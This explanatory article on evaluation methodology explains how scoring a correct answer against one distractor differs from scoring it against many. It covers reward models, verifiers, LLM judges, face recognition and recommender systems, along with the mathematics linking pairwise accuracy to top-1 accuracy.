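# Ranking a correct answer against many distractors versus single pairwise comparisons

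## What does it mean to test a scorer against one wrong answer or many?

A scorer is any system that scores or ranks the answers to a question. For example, the ranker in a search engine orders documents for a query. Several more kinds of scorer have come into use with language models. A reward model is a neural network trained to give a response a numerical score for quality. A verifier does the same for correctness, mostly on math and code problems. A judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers or choose among them.

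An evaluator tests a scorer by checking whether it rates the correct answer to a question above one or more wrong answers. The wrong answers are called distractors in educational testing and negatives in search and contrastive learning. A test with one distractor is a pairwise comparison. With K distractors, the scorer rates K + 1 candidates, and the evaluator can check whether the correct answer scores higher than all the others.

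Testing a scorer, or reward model, by itself is cheaper and easier to interpret than training a language model with it and evaluating the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls such a full training run the gold standard, but prohibitively expensive. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a language model on people's preferences.) According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the result also depends on the training algorithm, the network's architecture and the amount of computation, so a disappointing language model may be due to any of these and not to the reward model.

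Much the same happens when a scorer only picks among finished answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), one model wrote solutions to grade-school problems and a separate verifier chose among them. A large writing model with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. The share of problems solved therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the candidates, so an evaluator has to hold the candidates fixed to measure the verifier.

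Most reward models and verifiers score each answer alone, from only the question and that answer. The scores are compared afterwards, so adding another distractor cannot change the existing ones. A judge can also work this way, or it can read several answers in one prompt and pick the best, in which case the other answers may affect how it judges each one. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether responses make proper use of what a system knows about its user, ran the same five judges both ways on 403 pairs. When they rated each response alone from 1 to 5, they scored the better response higher in 63.0% of the pairs and tied nearly all the rest. They chose correctly 89.0% of the time when they read both responses together.

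### One question, five answers

A scorer that rates each answer alone might be given this question: "Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. How many does she have left?" The correct answer is 39. Here are four wrong answers, with made-up scores.

| Answer | How someone might reach it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (correct) | 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 9 | 2.1 |
| 48 | forgets to take away the 9 | 2.6 |
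| 37 | works out 4 × 12 as 46 | 1.4 |
| 57 | adds the 9 | 0.3 |
| 7 | adds 4 and 12, then takes away 9 | −1.2 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons between one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct one scores higher. A pairwise test typically has one such comparison per question, so the question about Maya's pencils counts as either a hit or a miss, depending on the distractor. It is a hit if the evaluator chose 57, which scores 0.3 against the correct answer's 2.1, and a miss if the evaluator chose 48. A distractor drawn at random from the four has a three in four chance of giving a hit.

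*All-pairs accuracy* removes that luck by averaging over every correct-wrong pair among the candidates. Here, three of the four pairs are hits, so the accuracy is 75%. Evaluators with many answers per question sometimes use only some of the pairs. For example, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and drew five correct-wrong pairs from them.

The *per-question win rate*, or U, is the share of wrong answers in the whole pool that the correct answer outscores. If the four distractors are the entire pool, U is 0.75. If they are a sample from a larger pool, 0.75 is a rough estimate of U.

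*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of questions on which the correct answer scores above all K distractors. On this question it is zero, because 48 ranks above 39. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives formulas for its reward-model benchmark that show how top-1 accuracy relates to pairwise comparisons. Each distractor gets a 1 if the correct answer beats it and a 0 if not, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1 for the pencils. All-pairs accuracy is the average of these numbers, and top-1 accuracy is their product, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

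The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. In our example, 39 comes second, so its reciprocal rank is 1/2. The average over all questions is the *mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, report MRR alongside top-1 accuracy because they consider top-1 alone rather strict. MRR is still most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. A drop from first place to second lowers a question's reciprocal rank by 1/2, while a drop from fourth to fifth lowers it by 1/20.

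All of these need a rule for ties, and the rule can matter a good deal. Zhou and Li's formulas require the correct answer to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, breaks ties at random instead. The judge in that paper could use any score from 0 to 100 but produced only about 20 distinct values, and roughly two thirds of the pairs it rated were tied.

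### What guessing earns

With K wrong answers, a scorer that guesses at random puts the correct answer first with probability 1/(K + 1). This chance level is 50% for a pair, 25% for four candidates and 10% for ten. For all-pairs accuracy, the chance level is 50% whatever the number of wrong answers, because a guess is right half the time on each pair. For MRR, it is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/(K + 1).

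| Candidates (K + 1) | Top-1 by chance | All-pairs by chance | MRR by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 0.29 |

Pairwise, all-pairs and top-1 accuracy are equal when there are two candidates, and can differ only when there is more than one distractor. A score of 60% is hard to interpret without the number of candidates, because 60% top-1 accuracy is close to guessing with two candidates but far above it with ten.

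A scorer can also fall below chance without favoring wrong answers. In Zhou and Li's results, a small language model prompted to rate each answer alone got 43.77% on pairs and 20.02% on top-1 among four. Ties are the likely reason, because the paper's formulas count every tie as a loss, and breaking ties at random would have raised both figures.

### Why pairs became the usual test

Pairs came into the testing of reward models by way of training. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they choose. They then fit the reward model with a formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person chooses A at

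$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the response the person chose. In the pencil example, the difference for 39 against 57 is 1.8, so the probability is 0.86 and the loss is 0.15. For 39 against 48, the difference is −0.5, so the probability is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Training changes the scores to reduce the loss, and it pushes about four times as hard on the second pair, which the scorer ranks in the wrong order.

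The formula uses only the differences between scores. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself, so it is natural to test a reward model by comparing answers to the same question.

Even developers who start with more than two answers tend to convert them to pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. According to Lambert, the developers then turned each ranking into all the pairs it contains, which gives 36 pairs for nine responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes another common method, in which developers sample several responses, label the best one "chosen", and label either the worst or a random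 one of the others "rejected". Some losses use a whole ranking at once, and with two responses they reduce to Bradley-Terry. But pairs remain common, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice.

When the data are pairs, a straightforward way to test a reward model is to hold some pairs back from training and count how many it gets right. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They built RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, with one chosen and one rejected response to each prompt.

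### What people use a scorer for

A pairwise test matches the way people train a reward model. It matches rather less well what they do with one afterwards.

One main use of a scorer is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers from a language model and keeping the one the scorer rates highest. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and estimated that the verifier improved performance about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. If the five pencil answers were the sample, best-of-N would return the wrong answer, 48, even though the scorer got three of the four pairs right. If the sample had only 39, 37 and 57, the same scorer would return the correct answer.

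Best-of-N selection closely resembles a test of top-1 accuracy, but a test usually has exactly one correct answer among the candidates, while a real set of samples may have twenty or none. N can also be far larger than the K of a typical test. When Cobbe and colleagues increased the number of solutions, results improved up to about 400 and then got worse. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of including a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Losing true quality by selecting or training too hard on an imperfect scorer's ratings is called overoptimization.

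Landesberg found that a judge's scores can correlate fairly well with reference scores overall but still do poorly at picking the best answer to a prompt. Across 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the correlation was 0.47, but choosing by the judge's scores captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to the same prompt.

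The other main use is training by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert says this loop runs over thousands or even millions of batches, with a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version.

Here the lower-ranked answers count too, because many of these algorithms use how far each answer's score is above or below an average. The five pencil scores average 1.04. A simple version of the method would push hardest towards 48, which is 1.56 above the average, and next hardest towards the correct 39, which is 1.06 above. It would also push slightly towards 37, and away from 57 and 7. So the training signal is partly right and partly wrong, and neither "75%" nor "zero" describes it well.

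### Harder, or different?

People add distractors to a test for different reasons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved from one wrong answer to three largely because a chance level of 25% leaves strong reward models more room to improve. If extra distractors only make a pairwise test harder, scores should fall but the ranking of scorers should stay the same. Zhou and Li's figures fit this view quite well. They scored the same answers both ways, and the eleven reward models in their main comparison rank in the same order on both measures. The best of the eleven gets 69.97% on pairs and 49.16% on top-1.

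Kim and colleagues have a different complaint, that a single comparison is unreliable because it covers one isolated case. Their test has one correct solution and nine wrong ones for each mathematics problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a model near the top of RewardBench scored lower on this test than the model that had come last on RewardBench. The new test also used different solutions, so the number of distractors may not have caused the reversal.

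The number of wrong answers that the correct one must beat at once can by itself change which scorer does better. Suppose two scorers rank the answers to the pencil question and one other, each with four distractors. Scorer A puts the correct answer second both times, while scorer B puts it first on one question and fourth on the other. A wins six of the eight pairs and B wins five, so A has the higher all-pairs accuracy, 75% to 62.5%. But B has the higher top-1 accuracy, 50% to zero. It remains to be settled whether such reversals are rare, so that the two formats differ in practice only in difficulty, or whether testing against one wrong answer measures something different about a scorer than testing against many.

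## How does the score change as wrong answers are added?

When a scorer rates each answer to a question separately, the correct answer outscores some fraction U of a large pool of wrong answers, so it beats one randomly chosen distractor with probability U. If an evaluator draws K distractors independently, the correct answer keeps the same score in every comparison, so it beats all K with probability $U^K$. For example, a correct answer that outscores 90% of the pool ranks first against three distractors with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

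U differs from question to question. If E[ ] stands for the average over all questions, then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = p = E[U], \qquad \text{top-1 accuracy} = E[U^K].$$

*How many faces can be recognized?* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2016) proves this identity for classifiers, such as systems that name the person in a photo. A system that chooses among k people has k − 1 wrong options, so its expected accuracy is $E[U^{k-1}]$.

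The same formula gives the chance level. If a scorer gives every answer a random number, the correct answer is equally likely to take any rank in the pool, so U is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and the average of $U^K$ is 1/(K + 1).

### Equal and unequal difficulty

Pairwise accuracy alone does not determine top-1 accuracy, but it does limit it:

$$p^K \le E[U^K] \le p.$$

The upper limit holds because U is at most 1, so multiplying it by itself cannot make it larger. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Because $U^K$ curves upward as U increases, its average is at least as large as the Kth power of U's average.

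Top-1 accuracy equals $p^K$ when every question is equally hard for the scorer. Each new distractor then removes the same fraction of the remaining successes. At the other extreme, the scorer beats every wrong answer on some questions and none on the rest. The first distractor already separates the two kinds of question, so adding more leaves top-1 accuracy at $p$. With $p = 0.9$, top-1 accuracy ranges from 0.729 to 0.9 for three distractors, from 0.387 to 0.9 for nine, and from almost zero to 0.9 for 99.

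Engineers who test fingerprint and face matchers often use the equal-difficulty formula. Slides by the research organization Noblis (2016) give the chance of at least one false match in a search of N records as $1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$, where FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. This equals $1-U^K$ with $U = 1-\text{FMR}$ and $K = N$, where U is the same for every search.

With two distractors, there is an exact expression for the gap between real scores and the equal-difficulty formula:

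$$E[U^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(U).$$

The variance of U measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the questions. A test with two distractors depends on this variance, but a pairwise test cannot measure it. With only one distractor per question, the evaluator sees a list of hits and misses, and that list averages 90% hits whether the scorer has U = 0.9 on every question or U = 1 on 90% of questions and U = 0 on the rest.

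Zhou and Li's results roughly show where real reward models fall between the limits. Their best model had a top-1 accuracy of 49% among four answers. At its pairwise accuracy, that figure would be 34% with equal difficulty and 70% with all-or-nothing difficulty.

### Two scorers that change places

Suppose scorer A has U = 0.9 on every question, while scorer B has U = 1 on 80% of questions and U = 0.4 on the other 20%. B's pairwise accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, slightly below A's 0.9. With three distractors, B's top-1 accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.813, well above A's 0.9³ = 0.729.

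| Distractors (K) | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.800 |
| 99 | 0.00003 | 0.800 |

A and B swap places as soon as there is a second distractor. A makes occasional mistakes on every question, so a longer list gives it more chances to make one. B's mistakes are confined to a fifth of the questions, and by K = 3 its score has little further to fall.

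As K grows, only questions with U very close to 1 still contribute to top-1 accuracy. A correct answer that outscores 99% of the pool (U = 0.99) ranks first 91% of the time against nine distractors, 37% of the time against 99, and almost never against 999. In the limit, top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which no wrong answer in the pool scores higher than the correct one.

### Pairwise accuracy as an area under a curve

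The reversal can also be shown on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool for judging a score. For each possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of correct answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

AUC differs from pairwise accuracy because an ordinary ROC curve pools all the questions, so the correct answer to one question is also compared with the wrong answers to others. Suppose the correct and wrong answers score 5 and 4 on one question, and 2 and 1 on a second. The scorer gets both questions right, but only three of the four possible pairs across the pool, so the AUC is 0.75. If the two wrong scores are swapped, the scorer gets the second question wrong, with 2 against 4, but the AUC is still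 0.75 because the pool contains the same correct and wrong scores.

Biometrics researchers disagreed for some years about whether ranking results add any information to pairwise error rates. Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2005), in *The relation between the ROC curve and the CMC*, argued that they do not when a matcher ranks people by sorting its pairwise scores. (The CMC, or cumulative match characteristic, is the share of searches that place the right person in the top one, two, three and so on.) Experiments by Ross and Brian DeCann, described in Ross's *Relating ROC and CMC Curves* (2016), contradict this. They took the scores from a system that recognizes people by their walk and reassigned them among invented people, so that some were much easier to confuse than others. The pool of scores did not change and the AUC stayed at 0.980, but top-1 accuracy fell from 99% to 75%. With a stronger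 face-recognition system, whose AUC was 0.999, top-1 accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7%.

*On the Relation Between ROC and CMC (2023)* explains the discrepancy. The ranking results follow from the average of ROC curves drawn separately for each person, but not from a pooled curve. An evaluator who wants an AUC to measure pairwise accuracy on the same question must therefore avoid pooling across questions. This matters for judges like the one Landesberg tested, whose scores reflected differences between prompts more than differences between answers.

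Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, define a suitable curve, which they call the reversed ROC. For each question, set the cutoff so that a share f of that question's wrong answers lie above it. Then let R(f) be the share of questions on which the correct answer clears its cutoff. The area under R is exactly E[U], and a rearrangement of their main theorem gives top-1 accuracy as a weighted average of the same curve:

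$$E[U^K] = \int_0^1 R(f)\,K(1-f)^{K-1}\,df.$$

When K = 1, the weight $K(1-f)^{K-1}$ is the same across the whole curve. As K rises, the weight shifts toward the left edge, where f is small. The weighted average of f is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.5 for one distractor, 0.1 for nine and 0.01 for 99. A pairwise test therefore measures how the correct answer does against wrong answers of every quality, but as distractors are added, the score depends more on the few wrong answers that the scorer rates highest.

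If one scorer's curve is at least as high as another's at every f, the first scorer does at least as well for every K. The order can reverse only if the curves cross. In the example, B's curve starts at 0.8 and A's starts at 0. The curves cross at f = 0.1, where A's jumps to 1, and B's does not reach 1 until f = 0.6.

### When scores follow a normal distribution

Psychologists had a similar problem with experiments in which a person must pick out the one signal among m alternatives. They needed to compare results from experiments with different m. Signal detection theory assumes that the wrong alternatives produce impressions with a normal distribution, and that the correct one produces impressions with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The probability of a correct choice is

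$$P_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. This is $E[U^K]$ again. If the correct answer scores x, it outscores a share Φ(x) of the wrong answers, so Φ(x) is U, and m − 1 is K.

Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, worked out d′ for values of m up to 1,000. The formula gives these probabilities of a correct choice:

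| d′ | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2.50 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

If the normal model holds, scores of 85% on pairs, 70% among four options and 50% among ten correspond to about the same ability. A pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to 78% among four options, slightly above the 72.9% expected under equal difficulty.

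Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, point out that the correct alternative only has to beat the highest of the m − 1 wrong ones. The highest of several normal draws is itself roughly normal, so they replace the integral with an ordinary normal probability:

$$P_m \approx \Phi\left(\frac{d'-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right).$$

The constant $\mu_m$ is roughly the highest value among the wrong alternatives. It rises from 0 for two alternatives to 0.84 for four and 3.24 for 1,000, while $\sigma_m$ falls from 1.41 to 1.06 over the same range. With d′ = 1.81, the probability of choosing correctly among 1,000 alternatives is therefore about 9%.

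Under the normal model, a scorer with a higher d′ does better for every m, so adding distractors makes the test harder but never changes the order of the scorers. Zhou and Li's best reward model fits this fairly closely. Its pairwise accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, which predicts 47% accuracy among four answers, about two points below its actual accuracy. Their reward models also keep the same order, as the normal model predicts. The order can reverse when scorers have differently shaped score distributions, for instance when one gives correct answers much more variable scores than another does.

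### From a few distractors to many

An evaluator who has n distractors for each question can work out top-1 accuracy for any smaller number without a new test. If the correct answer beats V of the n distractors, it wins against

$$\binom{V}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

of the possible sets of K. For the question about Maya's pencils, the correct answer beats three of the four distractors. There are six ways to choose two distractors and three of them avoid 48, so the estimate for K = 2 is 0.5.

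According to Zheng and colleagues, an unbiased estimate of $U^K$ exists only if K is no larger than the number of distractors in the data. In another made-up example, scorer C has U = 1 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, while scorer D has U = 0.95 on 80% of questions and 0.7 on the other 20%.

| Distractors (K) | Scorer C | Scorer D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
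| 3 | 0.756 | 0.755 |
| 9 | 0.567 | 0.512 |
| 99 | 0.500 | 0.005 |

C and D score the same with one or two distractors and almost the same with three, so no realistic test with four candidates would distinguish them. With 99 distractors, C gets half the questions right and D almost none, because D always ranks a few wrong answers above the correct one. A small test rarely includes those wrong answers.

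Estimating U for each question and raising the estimate to the power K gives results that are too high on average. The estimate for the pencil question is 0.75, and its square is 0.56, whereas counting sets gives 0.5. The worst case is a correct answer that beats every distractor in the data. Its estimated U is 1, so its predicted chance of coming first is 1 for any number of distractors. If the true U is 0.9 and there are nine distractors, the correct answer beats all nine 39% of the time.

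The neuroscientist Kendrick Kay and colleagues (2008) reduced this problem by smoothing. They had built a system that worked out from a brain scan which of 1,750 photographs a person was looking at, with over 75% accuracy, and wanted to know how it would do with more photographs. For each scan, they fitted a smooth curve to the scores of the wrong photographs, so that a little of the curve lay above the highest score they had seen. According to Zheng and colleagues, Kay's team concluded that accuracy would stay above 10% until there were about $10^{9.5}$ photographs, or three billion. Nobody can check this estimate directly, and it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

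Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, used a different method to predict accuracy with more classes. They computed the accuracy for every number of classes up to the number they had, found a distribution of U that fitted all these figures, and extrapolated from it. They tested the method on printed characters in Telugu, an Indian script, by predicting accuracy on 400 characters from a sample of 20 or 100.

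| Classifier | Actual accuracy, 400 characters | Predicted from 20 | Predicted from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 98.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 88.2% | 72.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.5% | 67.3% | 59.7% |

Predictions from 100 characters were within about five percentage points of the actual accuracy. Those from 20 were off by up to 17 points and greatly overestimated the two weaker classifiers. Kay's method did worse on the neural network, predicting 49% or 39% from 20 characters, depending on the smoothing setting. But it did better on faces. When Zheng and colleagues predicted accuracy on 1,672 people from a sample of 400, the typical error was 2.4 points with the better version of Kay's method and 5.0 points with their own.

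Slavutsky and Benjamini combined the two kinds of information in CleaneX, which trains a small neural network to estimate U from the scores of the correct answer and the wrong ones. Training adjusts the estimates until their powers, averaged over the data, match the accuracies the classifier achieved with smaller numbers of classes. The evaluator then raises the estimates to a higher power. CleaneX's errors were 18% to 32% lower than those of the 2017 method on three real datasets of images, faces and brain scans, but Kay's method beat it by 38% on faces.

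No method was best in every case, and Slavutsky and Benjamini attribute much of the remaining error to which classes happened to be in the first sample. They started from 10 classes in one experiment and 200 in the others, and predicted accuracy for 5 to 10 times as many. The reward-model tests described earlier have three or nine distractors, which is a weak basis for predicting how a reward model will do when it chooses among hundreds of answers.

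### A million distractors

The best-known test run at very different values of K comes from face recognition. By 2015, several systems were close to perfect on the leading benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which most researchers used to test whether a system could tell if two photos showed the same person. In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) built a harder test from about a million Flickr photos of more than 690,000 people. Given a photo of a known person, a system had to find another photo of the same person among distractors, whose number ranged from 10 to a million.

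With ten distractors, the leading systems all scored above 95% on photos of celebrities, but with a million, their scores spread to between about 35% and 75%. Two simple baseline methods fell below 10%. The company NTechLab had the best celebrity result at 73.3%, just ahead of Google's FaceNet at 70.5%. On a second set, which included photos of the same people decades apart, FaceNet scored 74.6%, NTechLab 52.7%, and one university system 12.3%.

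Face recognition results on pairs hardly changed with the size of the collection. A pairwise test measures the share of wrong faces that a system accepts, and adding more faces of the same kind leaves that share about the same. But a system that wrongly accepts one face in 10,000 will find about one false match among 10,000 faces and about 100 among a million.

Scores fell sharply, but they would have fallen much further if all the photos had been equally difficult. A system that was right 99.9% of the time with ten distractors would then have had a $0.999^{100{,}000}$ chance of being right with a million, which is effectively zero. Scores of 35% to 75% were possible only because many photos had a U within about a millionth of 1, while others were much harder.

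The MegaFace figures are now out of date. A 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that, with good portrait photos, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. MegaFace's photos were far less controlled, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress exactly. NIST's current test still includes a collection of 12 million, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

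### If the assumptions fail

The identity $E[U^K]$ assumes that the evaluator draws distractors independently from a fixed pool, but real tests often violate this assumption. A language model that writes three wrong solutions may make the same mistake in all of them, and three near-copies are only slightly harder to beat than one. Top-1 accuracy will then be higher than $E[U^K]$. It will be lower if the evaluator draws from a small, varied pool without repeating any distractor. If the test includes all four wrong answers to the pencil problem, the correct answer cannot come first, because 48 is always present and outscores it. Four independent draws from the same pool would miss 48 with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%.

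A wider range holds however the evaluator chooses the distractors. If p is the average pairwise accuracy over the K distractors in the test, then

$$1 - K(1-p) \le \text{top-1 accuracy} \le p.$$

A scorer reaches the lower limit when no two of its mistakes fall on the same question, so each mistake makes it miss a different question. For p = 0.9, top-1 accuracy can range from 0.7 to 0.9 with three distractors and from 0.1 to 0.9 with nine. If the lower limit is zero or negative, top-1 accuracy can be zero, as it was for the scorer in the last section that won 75% of its pairs but always ranked the correct answer second of five.

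The pool also has to stay the same as K grows. If an evaluator starts with one easy distractor and then adds harder ones, the score drops both because K is larger and because U is lower. The extrapolation methods have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues note that no method can predict accuracy on new classes if the first ones are easy to tell apart and the new ones are not.

Ties cause a different problem. If a judge gives every answer the same score and the evaluator counts each tie as half a win, U is 0.5 on every question. With three distractors, the formula then predicts that the correct answer ranks first 12.5% of the time, but breaking the ties at random puts it first 25% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest treating random tie-breaking as a tiny amount of noise in each score. The noise moves the correct answer above or below the answers it tied with, so U varies and the formula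 gives 25%. If ties count as losses, the formula works unchanged as long as U includes only the wrong answers that score strictly lower.

Finally, the scorer has to rate each answer without seeing the others. None of the three Telugu classifiers does this, because each learns its categories jointly, but the predictions from 100 characters were still reasonable. A judge that reads all the candidates in one prompt may violate this condition much more, and then the question has no single U to raise to a power.

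## What happens when a search or recommendation system is ranked against a sample of wrong items?

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue, such as films or products, for each user. To test one, researchers usually hide an item that the user chose and check how high the system ranks it. The hidden item, usually called the relevant item, is the correct answer, and the other items in the catalogue are the distractors. Because the catalogue is finite, an evaluator can rank the relevant item against all of them and get an exact result.

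Ranking every item for every user can take a lot of computation. MovieLens 20M, a popular dataset of film ratings, has 138,493 users and 26,729 films, so a full ranking requires about 3.7 billion scores. Sampling 100 random films per user reduces that to about 14 million. Cañamares and Castells (2020), in *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, trace this shortcut to Yehuda Koren, who used 1,000 random items in 2008. Later work on recommendation often used about 100, whether the catalogue held 4,000 items or two million. Cañamares and Castells add that search researchers generally rank every document.

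### Measures for the top of the list

People rarely look past the first few recommendations, so most measures reward a high rank. Suppose each user has one relevant item, at rank r in a catalogue of n items. The *hit rate at k* is the share of users for whom r is at most k. Here k is a position in the list, while K is still the number of distractors. The hit rate at 1 is top-1 accuracy.

*Normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, also rewards a better position within the top k:

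$$\text{NDCG at } k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} & \text{if } r \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When one item is correct, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is 1 if that item ranks first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. Reciprocal rank falls faster, to 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), computed separately for each user, equals the per-question win rate, U = (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the correct item's rank among n items. Moving that item from 101st to 100th raises this AUC as much as moving it from second to first.

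### A different winner for each sample size

In 2020, Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that the shortcut can put recommenders in the wrong order, even if the evaluator repeats the sampling without limit. Of the n − 1 other items, r − 1 rank above the relevant one, so a randomly sampled item does so with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1), or 1 − U. With K independent draws, the number of sampled items above the relevant one follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. The rank within the sample, $\tilde r$, is one more than that:

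$$\tilde r \sim 1 + \text{Binomial}\left(K, \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right).$$

If M(i) is the value that a measure gives to rank i, the expected result of the sampled test is

$$E[M(\tilde r)] = \sum_{i=1}^{K+1} P(\tilde r = i)\,M(i).$$

For the hit rate at 1, this is the $U^K$ of the last section.

Suppose the relevant item ranks 100th in a catalogue of 10,000. A random sample of 99 other items will contain, on average, about one that ranks above it. The item will therefore almost certainly place in the top ten when ranked against the sample, even though it is well outside the top ten of the full catalogue.

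Krichene and Rendle's example has three recommenders, five users and 10,000 items. Recommender A ranks the relevant item 100th for every user. B ranks it 40th for two users and below 4,000th for the other three. C ranks it second for one user and between 212th and 5,342nd for the rest. Their formula gives these mean reciprocal ranks:

| Sampled items (K) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
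| 99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Whole catalogue | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 |

C is ten times better than the others on the full catalogue because it is the only one that ever ranks a relevant item near the top. It comes second with 10 sampled items, last with 99 and first with 500. The hit rate at 10 is even more sensitive to the sample size, and needs about 5,000 sampled items to give the right order.

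Repeating the test does not reveal the problem. A and B both have a true hit rate at 10 of zero, but when Krichene and Rendle drew a sample of 99 items 1,000 times, the measured rate rounded to 1.000 for A and 0.400 for B every time.

The full version of *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* reports a similar reversal with real recommenders and the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M. Recommender Z was the best of three at placing the relevant film in the top ten, but it ranked the film very low for more than 1,600 users. Recommender X was the worst at placing the film in the top ten but rarely ranked it very low. When the relevant film was ranked against 100 sampled films, X came first on hit rate, NDCG and reciprocal rank, and the order of the three recommenders on hit rate was fully reversed.

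### Why the measures become alike

With one sampled item, the relevant item can only come first or second. It comes first with probability U, so any measure has the expected value

$$E[M(\tilde r)] = M(2) + U\,[M(1) - M(2)].$$

When the relevant item is ranked against a single sampled wrong item, a metric's expected value is a linear function of AUC, or pairwise accuracy, which is the probability that the relevant item ranks above a random wrong one. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) concludes that every metric that scores first place higher than second will therefore order recommenders the same way, by their average AUC. Hit rate at 2 or more cannot distinguish between recommenders, because the relevant item is always in the top two.

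The differences between measures return gradually as the sample grows. With K sampled wrong items, the binomial formula makes the expected value of any measure a polynomial of degree at most K in U, the share of all wrong items ranked below the correct one. A measure that separates first place from tenth in a catalogue of 10,000 needs very high powers of U, because U is 1 for first place and 0.9991 for tenth. AUC needs only the first power, so its expected value is correct for any sample size.

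### Correcting the sampled score

The simplest correction scales the sampled rank up to the size of the catalogue before applying the measure:

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{K}.$$

This estimate of the rank is right on average but coarse. With 100 sampled items out of 10,000, the possible estimates are about 1, 101, 201 and so on. *Breaking the Top-$K$ Barrier* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, puts the expected error at half the gap between these values or more, which is at least 50 places here. In the MovieLens test, only a film that came first in its sample got an estimated rank in the top ten, so the corrected hit rate and NDCG at 10 were identical. Krichene and Rendle still found this correction better than no correction in every comparison.

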